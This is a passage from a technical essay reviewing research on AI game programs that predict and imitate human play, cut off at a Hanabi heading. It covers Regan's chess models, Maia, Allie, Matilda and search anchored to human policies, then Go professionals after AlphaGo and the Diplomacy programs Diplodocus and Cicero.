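p(a|s) = exp(β · Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s,b))

Here Q is the true chance of winning after a move. A player with β = 0 moves at random, and play approaches perfection as β grows. With three moves to choose from, the model gives:

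| Move | Chance of winning | Weaker player, β = 5 | Stronger player, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 47% | 72% |
| B | 55% | 36% | 27% |
| C | 40% | 17% | 1% |

The model predicts that people agree more with a perfect player as they get stronger and when the best move is much better than the others. Both predictions fit the data, at least roughly. But the model also predicts that equally good moves are equally popular and that the best move is the likeliest at every level of skill. If people chose this way, a perfect player would match human moves as often as any predictor could, so it could not fall behind the imitator, as it does in two rows of the ten-position example. By this measure, the two goals conflict only where people depart from the softmax.

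One result suggests ties are not the main reason imitators predict human moves better than engines do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted positions by how much better the best move was than the second best, by Stockfish's evaluation. Maia and Leela both matched more human moves as this difference grew, and Maia's lead over Leela stayed roughly constant. If the lead came mainly from ties, it should have shrunk in positions with only one good move. Mistakes must explain much of the lead, although some of those mistakes may be Leela's.

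### Equal moves that people do not treat equally

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master (the chess title below grandmaster), has tested the prediction about equally good moves. The work began with a model of how players of different strength choose moves, which Regan and Haworth (2011) presented in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. An engine scores every move, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

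ln p_i = e^((δ_i / s)^c) · ln p_0

Here p_0 is the probability of the engine's preferred move, and p_i is the probability of a move that scores δ_i lower. The parameter s is the player's sensitivity. If the best move has a probability of 60%, a move that scores s lower has a probability of 0.6^2.72, or 25%. With a smaller s, the same drop happens at a smaller score difference, which means the player notices finer differences. The parameter c, for consistency, controls how quickly the probability falls for larger mistakes. Like the softmax, this formula makes the best move the most likely and gives moves with equal scores equal probabilities.

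People do not behave this way. In *When is a Law "Natural"?*, Regan (2012) looked at positions where the engine Rybka gave two moves exactly the same score after 13 rounds of search. Players chose the move that Rybka listed first 58% of the time, whatever their rating and whatever the stage of the game. With three tied moves, the split was 44%, 32% and 24%. Among two-way ties, players chose the first-listed move 38,048 times, which Regan gives as 58.26%. (The post puts the total at 55,306, but the percentage fits 65,306, so one digit is probably wrong.)

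The preference also appears among bad moves. When players chose one of two tied moves that were both at least a full pawn worse than the best move, they chose the first-listed one 827 times and the other 565 times.

The way Rybka orders its list is a more likely cause of this than rounding. Rybka searches one move deeper in each round, and a move whose score only rises to equal another's stays below it, so the first-listed move has often looked better at a shallower depth. Regan's tentative explanation is that people notice the same superficial advantage. Rybka reports scores in hundredths of a pawn, and Regan estimated that the first-listed move's true score is higher by only about a third of a hundredth. That is too small to explain a 58–42 split, which requires a difference of about 1.5 hundredths in the model.

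Ties for the best move occur in over 13% of positions, but the 58% figure is not enough to work out how much accuracy an engine loses because of them. If people split 58 to 42 in every tied position, always in favour of the first-listed move, an engine that plays that move would lose nothing. But people might instead split 90 to 10, with the popular move listed first in 60% of tied positions. They would still play the first-listed move 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), but the engine's accuracy in those positions would be 32 points lower than an imitator's. Over all positions, the loss would be about four points.

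### Where systematic mistakes break the model

A trap is a move that looks good until the player sees far enough ahead. Suppose move B seems half a pawn better than move A after a short look, but actually loses two pawns. A model based on the true values predicts that A is the likelier choice at every skill level. But if 70% of weak players stop at the short look, most of them will play B. As players improve and more of them see the refutation, A becomes the most popular move. The same switch occurs in the last two positions of the ten-position example, and it would explain why Maia networks trained on weak and strong players so often have different first choices.

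Regan proposed to account for this by using an engine's scores at many depths. Every player would have some chance of choosing a move on a superficial view and some chance of choosing on a deep one, with strong players taking the deep view more often. The single-depth version is good enough for detecting cheats, but Regan wrote in a 2017 TalkChess forum post that it only partly explains how traps work. It also could not settle whether people move their knights more often than the value of those moves justifies.

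People also make larger errors in lopsided positions. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, measured this in 726,120 positions from tournaments played between 2010 and 2012. The average error, in pawns, grew almost in proportion to either side's advantage. The pattern was largely the same across human skill levels and about half as strong in games between computers.

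It may be partly reasonable for players to make more errors in lopsided positions, where losing a pawn's worth of advantage affects their expected score less. On the curve that Regan and colleagues fitted to game results, slipping from one pawn ahead to level lowered a player's expected score by about 18 points out of 100, while slipping from four pawns ahead to three lowered it by less than five. A model that measures Q in pawns will therefore predict too few errors in lopsided positions, and measuring Q as a chance of winning should correct some of that.

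The team also tested whether deliberate risk-taking could explain the pattern. If it did, the evaluation at which players made their smallest errors should shift by about a pawn when they faced much stronger or weaker opponents. Players still made their smallest errors in equal positions, which favours the other explanation, that people judge a loss relative to the size of the advantage.

People also steer games towards positions with fewer reasonable moves than computers do. They did so even in "freestyle" tournaments, where teams of people consulted engines but made the final choice themselves. When only one move avoids disaster, players of very different strength will find it, so this preference makes people agree with engines more often without making them better at chess.

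### Stronger players agree more with engines

Raw agreement with an engine is therefore a poor measure of skill, because it ignores how forced the moves were. Regan's model accounts for this by calculating how often a player of a given rating should choose the engine's first move in the positions that occurred. When Regan and Haworth fitted the model to tournament games, the results changed smoothly with each 100-point step in Elo rating. This is good evidence that stronger players choose the engine's preferred moves more often, and it lets the model estimate a player's rating from the moves alone.

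This agrees with the earlier results for Stockfish and the strongest Leela networks, which matched strong players' moves more often than weak players'.

*CSE702 Week 3*, a set of notes for a seminar at Buffalo, defines two measures to separate ties from mistakes. T1-match counts only the move that the engine lists first, while EV-match also counts any move of equal value. In positions with two equal best moves, a player who always chose the second would score 0% on T1-match and 100% on EV-match. The difference between the two measures is the share of moves that differ from the engine's first choice only because of a tie. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* describes a later version of the model, adjusted so that its projections of both measures are correct on average for players at each rating.

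### Did Go professionals move towards AI?

If stronger players agree more with engines, a population of players should also agree more with engines as it improves. Go professionals provided a test of this after 2016, when programs far stronger than any person appeared. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move against Lee Sedol.

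*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019 with the choices of Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Before February 2017, when the first free program stronger than the best professionals came out, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards this loss shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. The number of moves that lowered the chance of winning by ten points or more fell by 34%.

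Professionals also chose Leela Zero's first choice more often. Choi and colleagues compared players younger than 27 with older ones, since they expected the young to use the programs more:

| Share of moves that were | Extra rise among younger players |
|---|---|
| Leela Zero's first choice | 3.1 points |
| among its top three | 2.5 points |
| among its top five | 1.8 points |

The younger players' agreement with Leela Zero's first choice rose by 1.3 points more than their agreement with its top five moves, so they must have switched to the first choice partly from moves ranked second to fifth. Some of the convergence was probably a change of convention among nearly equal moves, and the rest came from dropping worse ones.

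Memorising the program's openings could explain the increase in agreement, but it cannot fully explain how play changed. Younger professionals began to win 58.5% of their games against older ones, up from 53.1%. Shin and colleagues also found that moves nobody had played before became more common after the programs arrived, and that such moves were now associated with better decisions.

The timing and the exceptions suggest that the programs caused the improvement. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals. Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement among Korean professionals who had no access to the new programs because they were doing military service.

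In the data of Shin, Kim and Kim, the improvement was concentrated in the opening, within the first 50 moves, and the quality of moves 51 to 140 barely changed. Players can study the same opening positions repeatedly, but nearly every middlegame is new. A fixed engine's accuracy at predicting human moves should therefore have risen much less over whole games than in openings.

Two studies of longer periods suggest that the change in 2016 was less abrupt. Beheim examined 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and found only a modest, short-lived change in opening choices after the programs arrived. But that analysis concentrates on the first two moves of each game, where human and AI play was already similar, so it could easily miss changes a few moves later.

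Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They repeatedly placed a stone at a random empty point and used KataGo to estimate how it changed the prospects of every group and contested area. Their "tension" score is high when many parts of the board are strongly linked. In professional games between 1980 and 2026, tension rose towards the level of a strong engine. The rise began after 2008, was steepest around 2016 to 2019 and then levelled off.

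The programs of 2008 were too weak to teach professionals much, so the early part of that rise may have another cause. In two habits, professionals have become less like the mixed group of tournament engines in the study. They now play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than their predecessors did.

### The human target changes over time

A program's accuracy at predicting human moves can change because people change, even if the program doesn't. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of Go games. The program matched human moves increasingly often over the whole period, and the match rate rose steeply after 2017. People's general improvement and their study of AI could both have contributed, but only the study of AI readily explains why the rise steepened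 when it did.

The same change can make an imitator less accurate. In the ten-position example, an imitator trained on the old games still predicts the once-popular mistake after people have improved. It now matches 20% of moves in the last two positions, so its overall accuracy falls from 64% to (6 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.20) / 10, or 58%. The perfect player's accuracy rises from 55% to 61% without any change in its play, making it the better predictor. Retraining the imitator on recent games would bring it back to 64%.

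## Can one program play better and predict humans better at once?

One program can improve at both, provided it starts out weaker than the people it imitates. In chess and Go, researchers have added look-ahead to human-trained networks, making them hundreds of rating points stronger and slightly better at predicting human moves. Predictions improve only if the look-ahead stays close to the network's own move probabilities. When it strays further, the program keeps getting stronger but its predictions get worse.

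### Putting a price on leaving human play

Suppose a program has two numbers for each move. One is τ(a), the probability that a human-trained policy gives the move (τ no longer stands for temperature here). The other is Q(a), the estimated chance of winning after it. The human-trained policy serves as the anchor policy. The program chooses its own probabilities, π, to maximise

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ), where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

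The first sum is the program's expected chance of winning, and λ sets the price of each unit of KL divergence from the anchor.

At the best π, moving a little probability from one move to another cannot raise the total. Adding a little probability to move a changes the total at the rate Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ, so this rate must be the same for every move. Solving for π(a) and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

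π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ)

If τ gives every move the same probability, this is the softmax model with β = 1/λ. A human anchor corrects that model's main faults, because two equally good moves keep their relative popularity among people and a popular mistake can remain the most likely move.

For example, three moves, A, B and C, might have anchor probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and winning chances of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, so that the least popular move, C, is the best.

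| λ | A | B | C | Expected chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anchor alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.531 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.538 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.553 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.587 |

As λ falls, the program plays better and its probabilities look less and less like the anchor's.

### Why a little search can improve prediction

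If the anchor matched human play perfectly, any departure from it would make the predictions worse, so search can improve them only by correcting errors in the anchor. Raw networks probably have such errors, since they miss some of what strong players see by looking ahead.

Suppose the people who face this position share the anchor's habits but also calculate a little, and play A, B and C 44%, 36% and 20% of the time. The anchor alone, with no search, has an excess cross-entropy of 0.068. With search, the program's excess drops to 0.018 at λ = 0.2 and reaches zero at λ = 0.1. It then rises to 0.075 at λ = 0.05, slightly worse than the anchor alone, and to 1.12 at λ = 0.02.

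The turning point follows a general rule. Write h(a) for the share of people who play move a. The program's cross-entropy is then

−Σ_a h(a) ln τ(a) − β Σ_a h(a) Q(a) + ln Σ_a τ(a) exp(β Q(a))

As β rises (and λ falls), this changes at the rate

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − Σ_a h(a) Q(a)

which is the program's expected chance of winning minus the players'. While the program plays worse than the players, the rate is negative and a lower λ improves the predictions. Once the program plays better than they do, a lower λ makes the predictions worse. The same holds for averages over many positions. The best predictor of this kind therefore plays exactly as well as the people it predicts, and in the example both have an expected chance of 0.538.

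So the two goals are compatible until the program plays as well as the people it predicts, and conflict after that. This rule applies to cross-entropy, not accuracy. It also assumes the same λ for every position and relies on the program's own value estimates to measure how well both it and the people play. The rule suggests that a program weaker than the people it imitates can improve at both goals. Maia 1900 has plenty of room to do so, because it plays hundreds of rating points below those people.

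### Monte Carlo tree search already has such a price

Ordinary MCTS does something very similar, although its designers did not derive it this way. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the usual formula for choosing which move to explore amounts to picking the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ τ(a) / π(a), with λ = c √N / (m + N)

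Here π(a) is the move's share of the visits so far, N is the number of passes, m is the number of legal moves and c is the constant from the search formula. (They count one extra visit for every move, to avoid dividing by zero.) Each visit raises a move's share and so lowers its score. The shares therefore settle towards the point where all the scores equal some common value α, which means

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

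This policy maximises Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(τ ‖ π). The order of the two policies in the KL divergence is reversed, but the effect is similar. In the three-move example, λ = 0.1 gives probabilities of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24, compared with 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20 before.

Jacob and colleagues, who build on this result, print a plus sign before the KL term, but it has to be a minus, as in the original. With a plus, the program could raise its total without limit by giving some human move a probability close to zero.

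The value of λ shrinks as the search goes on. For short searches, Jacob and colleagues leave out m, so λ equals c/√N. With c = 2 and values that run from −1 to +1, λ is 0.28 after 50 passes and 0.05 after 1,600. A longer search with the same c therefore departs further from the anchor.

In a short search, the visit shares follow the formula only loosely. Grill and colleagues proved a limit on the error in any move's share when the value estimates stay fixed. With 30 legal moves, the limit is 0.36 after 50 passes and 0.02 after 1,600. They also built a version that uses the exact solution instead of visit counts, which clearly outperformed the original on video games when each search had only five passes.

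### Gains in both at once

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea by running 50 passes of MCTS on top of networks trained on human games. For chess they used three of the Maia models. For Go they trained a 20-block network on professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The search used no engine, because the value estimates also came from networks trained on human games.

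The table shows how accuracy changed with c. Each Maia model predicted players in its own rating band. The "score" columns give the searching program's results in 1,000 games against its own raw network.

| c | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia 1900's score | Go network | Go network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
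| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As c falls, accuracy in every column rises to a peak and then drops, while the score keeps rising. At c = 2, Maia 1900 and the Go network predicted human moves best and were about 350 and 340 Elo points stronger than their raw networks. At c = 1, both won more than 90% of the points and still matched slightly more human moves than the raw networks did. At c = 0.5, they were even stronger but predicted human moves worse than the raw networks.

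Measured by cross-entropy, the clear gain in both strength and prediction ends at a score of around 88%, a little earlier than the accuracy figures suggest. A move with no visits would have a probability of zero, so Jacob and colleagues used a formula from Grill and colleagues to compute the exact policy at the end of each search. At c = 2, cross-entropy improved from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia 1900 and from 1.388 to 1.362 in Go. At c = 1, it was 1.443 for Maia 1900 and 1.391 in Go, both slightly worse than without search but within the margin of error.

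Search also narrows the program's move probabilities, which reduces random blunders, so part of the gain in strength might not have come from looking ahead. To check this, the team repeated the chess and Go matches with both sides at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows the raw network's probabilities too. At c = 2, the searching programs still scored 86.1% in chess and 85.3% in Go.

Several details fit the explanation that search stands in for human calculation. The best gain in accuracy from search rose from 0.2 points for players rated 1100 to 0.5 at 1500 and 1.1 at 1900. Search helped even more when a Maia model predicted players stronger than those it had learned from, which is consistent with the general rule because those players outplay it by more. Search also helped more in slower games, where people have more time to calculate. For 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in games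 with three minutes per player and about 2 points in the slowest games. The figures for the slowest games have a margin of error of about one point, but the trend also appears among 1500-rated players.

A strong program without a human anchor predicts human moves much less accurately. Jacob and colleagues tested three KataGo networks, ranging from upper-amateur to superhuman strength. The networks matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of human moves, at least 14 percentage points below the human-anchored Go network with search.

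### Why search had hurt Maia's predictions

These gains seem to contradict a 2020 result from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who measured a loss of 5 to 10 points when they added ten passes of search to Maia. Adding more passes made no difference, and the researchers left search out of Maia.

The number of passes can't explain the conflict. At the same c, ten passes keep a program closer to its anchor than fifty, because λ is larger. The greediest setting that Jacob and colleagues tried lost at most 3.7 points. The 2020 search must either have been tied much more weakly to Maia's probabilities or have gone wrong in some other way.

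The most likely explanation is the search settings. The 2020 paper does not give its value of c. Jacob and colleagues point to a later technical report by the Maia team, in which search with a standard engine's settings again made predictions much worse. An engine's designers choose those settings to win games, so there is no reason to expect them to suit a program that predicts people.

The provisional value that MCTS assigns to untried moves could also matter a great deal in such a short search. Some programs count an untried move as a loss, while others give it the position's current average value. Jacob and colleagues used the average value of the moves already tried.

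If a program instead counts untried moves as even, or 0, in a losing position where every move's real value is about −0.5, each move looks worse as soon as the program tries it. Ten passes may then go to ten different moves, so the visit counts carry almost no information about which move is best. The 2020 paper does not describe how its search handled untried moves, so it is unclear whether this happened to Maia.

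### Searching longer where people think longer

Zhang and colleagues played their program, Allie, against people, which Jacob and colleagues had not done with theirs. They added MCTS to Allie, using the value estimates it had learned from the results of human games.

One version of Allie made 50 search passes for every move. Another, called adaptive, made passes in proportion to the time Allie predicted a person would spend on the move, also averaging 50. Because λ falls as the passes increase, the adaptive version departs furthest from human habits in positions where people would think longest, and barely departs from them where people would move at once.

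Adding either kind of search to the network raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 55.7% to 55.9%. The improvement was among players rated 2300 and above, whose moves the adaptive version predicted better than the raw network did.

The team then collected 7,483 blitz games on Lichess between 2,412 people and five programs. Allie used its opponent's rating as an input, so ideally it would play at each opponent's level. The team grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured the gap between the program's performance rating and its opponents' average rating. The table leaves out one version that always played as a 2500-rated player.

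| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against players rated about 1100 | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest in rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 passes | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Adaptive search added 392 points to Allie's strength against the strongest opponents, almost exactly the amount it had been missing. Against the weakest, Allie played at about the right level without search, and search made it slightly too strong. This fits the rule that search helps a program imitate people only while it plays worse than they do.

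These differences barely show up in accuracy. The adaptive version performed 210 points better than the fixed one against 2500-rated players, yet the two had virtually the same accuracy. This is probably because a few critical moves decide many games, as Tian and Zhu suggested for Go.

Even with search, Allie did not play exactly like a human. In a survey after the games, players complained that it blundered late in the game and paused for a long time when only one move was reasonable. They knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected their answers.

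### Using a strong engine to predict strong players

The searches described so far relied on value estimates from human games. *Matilda* describes a program, also called Matilda, that uses evaluations from Stockfish to predict people. It starts with a frozen copy of the medium-sized Maia-3, which lists the 16 moves it considers most likely. Stockfish then scores each of these moves. A small network with 1.7 million parameters reads both sets of numbers and produces an adjustment, δ(a), for every move on the list:

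π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(δ(a))

This has the same form as the earlier solution, where the adjustment was Q(a)/λ, but Matilda learns its adjustments from human games. Stockfish can therefore influence its predictions heavily in some positions and not at all in others. All adjustments start at zero, so before training Matilda gives exactly the same predictions as Maia-3.

In blitz games, the kind Maia-3 learned from, the improvement grew steeply with rating:

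| Players' rating | Matilda's reduction in cross-entropy compared with Maia-3 |
|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | 0.4% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.2% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.6% |
| over 3000 | 18.5% |

For players rated above 3000, prediction accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The paper shows that a strong engine's judgement can improve predictions, but it does not measure how well Matilda plays, so it does not show that one program got better at both tasks.

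The blitz positions from players rated below 2800 had no engine evaluations, so the small gain there is not evidence that evaluations are useless at those ratings. Positions from rapid games, which are slower, did have Stockfish evaluations, and the improvement on them for players rated 2700 to 2800 was 6.8%. But Maia-3 had never trained on rapid games, so some of that gain must come from adapting to them. These figures are therefore not enough to determine the rating at which engine evaluations start to help.

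### Separating the engine from the extra training

Matilda trained on many games by elite players, which could have improved its predictions even without Stockfish. To separate the two effects, *Matilda* compares two smaller versions of the model. Both started from the same point and trained on the same games by players rated above 2800, in the same order, but only one received engine evaluations.

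The version without engine evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Adding Stockfish's evaluations reduced cross-entropy by a further 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. With evaluations from Leela, which searches in a very different way, the reductions for the same groups were 2.5%, 5.1% and 6.6%. Engine information therefore accounts for nearly all the improvement in the small versions, and the choice of engine hardly matters except for players rated above 3000.

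Above 3000, the full program improved on Maia-3 by 21.9%, about twice the 10.1% gain of the small version with Stockfish (blitz and rapid games combined). But the full program had trained on far more games, and there is no equally large version without engine evaluations for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the additional gain comes from the engine.

Stockfish's evaluations improve the predictions overall because elite players find its top move often enough. In the paired test, they played it in 49% of positions. When Maia-3's top move was at least a pawn worse than the best move and the player chose Stockfish's move instead, the evaluations reduced cross-entropy by 41%. When the player chose some other move, the evaluations made the predictions about 4% worse.

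A stronger engine also helped predict the moves of the very best players. For players rated above 3000, an earlier version of Matilda improved on Maia-3 by 18.0% when Stockfish searched to depth 14 and by 19.9% when it searched to depth 21. The deeper search made little difference for players rated 2800 to 3000.

### Is the engine capturing human calculation?

*Matilda* argues that the evaluations supply the careful calculation that a network without search lacks. This fits the finding that the gain was only 0.2% in the first ten ply, where players rely on memory, and 3% to 4% from the middlegame onwards. But players also calculate less when they are short of time, and Matilda's advantage over Maia-3 was larger for moves made with less than 10 seconds left (4.1%) than with more than a minute left (2.6%). The two groups of moves may have come from different players, so this comparison is only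 weak evidence against the explanation.

Cheating is a more serious concern, because a player who secretly copies Stockfish is very easy for Stockfish to predict. Engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up 76% to 98% of the raw data at ratings above 3000. The study removed them all, but some undetected cheats may remain.

Cheaters are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since predictions improved for 91% of the 105 remaining players above 3000, but they could have inflated it. For three publicly identified grandmasters rated above 2900, including the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, the gain was between 4% and 6%, less than half the average for their rating bands. Three players are too few to settle the question, and accounts with many games gained more than typical accounts, which could raise the average without any cheating.

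Go offers a cleaner test, because no program could beat top professionals before 2016. The study repeated the paired comparison with KataGo's human-trained network as the anchor and a KataGo search as the source of evaluations. Adding the evaluations reduced cross-entropy by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for games from 2025, a difference small enough to be chance. The earlier professionals could not have copied or studied with a superhuman program, so their agreement with the search must have come from their own reading of the board.

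For strong amateurs, the evaluations made practically no difference (−0.1% for players ranked 5 and 6 dan, and less than +0.1% for those ranked 7 dan and above). This could be because amateurs calculate too little for a search to help predict them, or because their games received a weaker analysis. KataGo searched each of 16 candidate moves separately in the professional games, but in the amateur games it split one search of 100 passes among 24 candidates and left almost two thirds of them unevaluated.

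## What changes when a program must play alongside people?

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a program can ignore human habits and still be safe against anyone. In a game with partners or more than two players, the best move depends on what the others will do, so a program that has only played against itself can do badly with people, however long it has trained.

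### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to pick each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against everyone. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. A program that predicted this could always play paper, winning 50% of rounds and losing 25%, while the equilibrium strategy would still only break even.

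Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can find such a strategy without any human data, given enough computation. They add that no amount of computation guarantees this in games that involve cooperation.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small invented games. In both, the program chooses its move on the assumption that the other player will play perfectly, and the other player then makes a mistake. In the competitive game, the mistake raises the program's score from the expected 3 points to 7. In the cooperative game, it lowers the shared score from the expected 8 to 1, the worst result possible.

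Coordination can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two players each choose left or right without talking, and both receive the same number of points:

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Program plays left | 10 | 0 |
| Program plays right | 0 | 8 |

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and each scores 10 points if both choose left, 8 if both choose right, and 0 if they differ. A program that starts self-play by choosing at random averages 5 points with left and 4 with right. Training therefore makes it choose left more often, which makes left better still, until it always chooses left and scores 10 with a copy of itself. But if people have settled on right and choose it 90% of the time, the program averages only 0.1 × 10 = 1 point with them, while a program that chose right would average 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. More self-play would not help, because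 left is already the best reply to a partner who plays left. The program needs information about people to learn which convention they use.

That information can be rough. Left is the better choice only if more than 8/18 of people, or 44%, choose it, so the program just needs to estimate whether the share is above or below 44%.

### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and a player without this help rarely does well. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

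When a game of Diplomacy ends without a winner, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of all the squares. A player with 10 centres facing three rivals with 8 each scores 100/292, or 34%. Scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%. But an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player as it would in a two-player zero-sum game, because the other six players can act together.

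MCTS is unsound when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues developed a different search, piKL-hedge, that also penalises departures from human play. Its penalty is based on KL(π ‖ τ), where π is the program's policy and τ the human anchor, while MCTS implicitly uses the reverse, KL(τ ‖ π). An imitation policy first proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders. The program then simulates the turn over and over. As the rounds go on, every simulated player's probability of choosing an action moves towards a value proportional to

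τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

as in the earlier formula for anchored play. Q(a) is now the average value of the action against what the others chose in earlier rounds. The program plays according to its average probabilities over all rounds. Q therefore depends on predictions of six other people, and the anchor keeps those predictions close to human habits.

Jacob and colleagues had one copy of the program play against six copies of the imitation policy:

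| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| no anchor | 46.5% |

In the chess and Go tests, loosening the anchor to human play always made the program stronger. Here the score peaks at λ = 0.001 and then falls, so some anchoring helped the program win. The peak is about six points above the score of the search with no anchor, with a standard error of 1.7 points on each figure. But the opponents were programs that imitate people, which favours a program that expects human habits. In a mixed pool of eight programs, the anchored search scored 32.9% and a similar search without an anchor scored 31.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The imitation policy scored 7.9%.

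At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy while playing better. At λ = 0.001, its predictions were less accurate, but still about six percentage points more accurate than those of the search with no anchor. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone.

### Diplodocus against people

DORA, an earlier program that learned through self-play without human data, shows how much the number of players matters. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it did well with copies of itself and poorly with anyone else. Jacob and colleagues found that it matched only 29.1% of human orders.

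Bakhtin and colleagues built a successor, Diplodocus, by adding the human anchor to self-play. They replaced the single λ with a range of values to account for both players who stick closely to human habits and those who play more purely to win. Diplodocus uses a low λ for its own moves, so it models other players as more conventional than itself.

The team tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

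| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play, stronger anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play, weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | as the best reply to a fixed imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | self-play only | 13% | 32 |

The ranks are by Elo rating among players with at least five games. Each score has a standard error of three or four points, so DORA was clearly weaker than the Diplodocus programs, but BRBot may not have been. In a larger test against other programs, BRBot scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot does worse because real people make fewer blunders than the imitation policy it trained against.

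As training continued, the Diplomacy program DORA and a similar program that had started from human play became worse at predicting human orders. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting them accurately. In chess, self-play versions of Leela predicted human moves better, or at least no worse, as they improved. The games probably differ because chess has better and worse moves whoever the opponent is, which pulls people and programs towards the same choices. In Diplomacy, a group of programs can settle on conventions that work only among themselves.

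### Cicero and negotiation

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines a version of piKL with a language model trained on messages from human games. Its anchor policy depends on the conversation. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, Cicero raises its estimate of the probability that England will do so, but by less if England would benefit from breaking the promise. Cicero chooses its own orders in response to these predictions, then writes messages that fit the plan.

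Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know they were facing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

This does not show that Cicero won by negotiating well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen further games with people. Cicero won nearly all of them, but it was less persuasive than the human players, and they could reliably identify it. (They had been asked to look out for programs, which may be why players in the earlier league hardly ever suspected one.)

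Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The best form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, which is indistinguishable from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. But copies of the same program can predict one another without talking, so messages may matter more with people.

### Hanabi and private conventions

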